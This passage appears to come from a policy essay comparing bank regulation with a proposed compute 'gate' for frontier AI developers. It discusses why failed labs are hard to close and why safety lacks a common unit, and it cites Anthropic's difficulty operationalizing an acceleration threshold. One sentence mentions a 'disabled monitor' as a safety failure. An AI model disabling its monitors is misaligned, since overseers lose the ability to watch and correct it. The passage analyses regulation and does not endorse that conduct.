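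Closing a bank is also easier than stopping a frontier developer. The United States has thousands of banks, and regulators can often sell a failed one to another over a weekend, with most customers barely affected. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and governments may see each company as a national asset. Bank regulators have had hundreds of failures to learn from, while a gate might produce two or three failures in its first few years.

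The trigger is much harder to copy, because safety has no common unit of measurement. Bank capital is measured in money, so accountants can add a loss on a mortgage to a loss on a bond, and a bank that is $10 million short can fix that by raising $10 million. With an AI model, nobody can say how many correctly refused requests would make up for one disabled monitor, or how much safer M has to become to qualify for another 10^26 FLOP.

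A threshold that sounds numerical can still be hard to apply. Anthropic's current policy treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a sign that AI is dramatically speeding up research. In its example, effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year and 81-fold in a year at double the pace. The July revision clarified that the threshold is not crossed if progress stays steady overall, even if it would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". A regulator that copied the banks' table of percentages would have the same difficulty at every step of the table.
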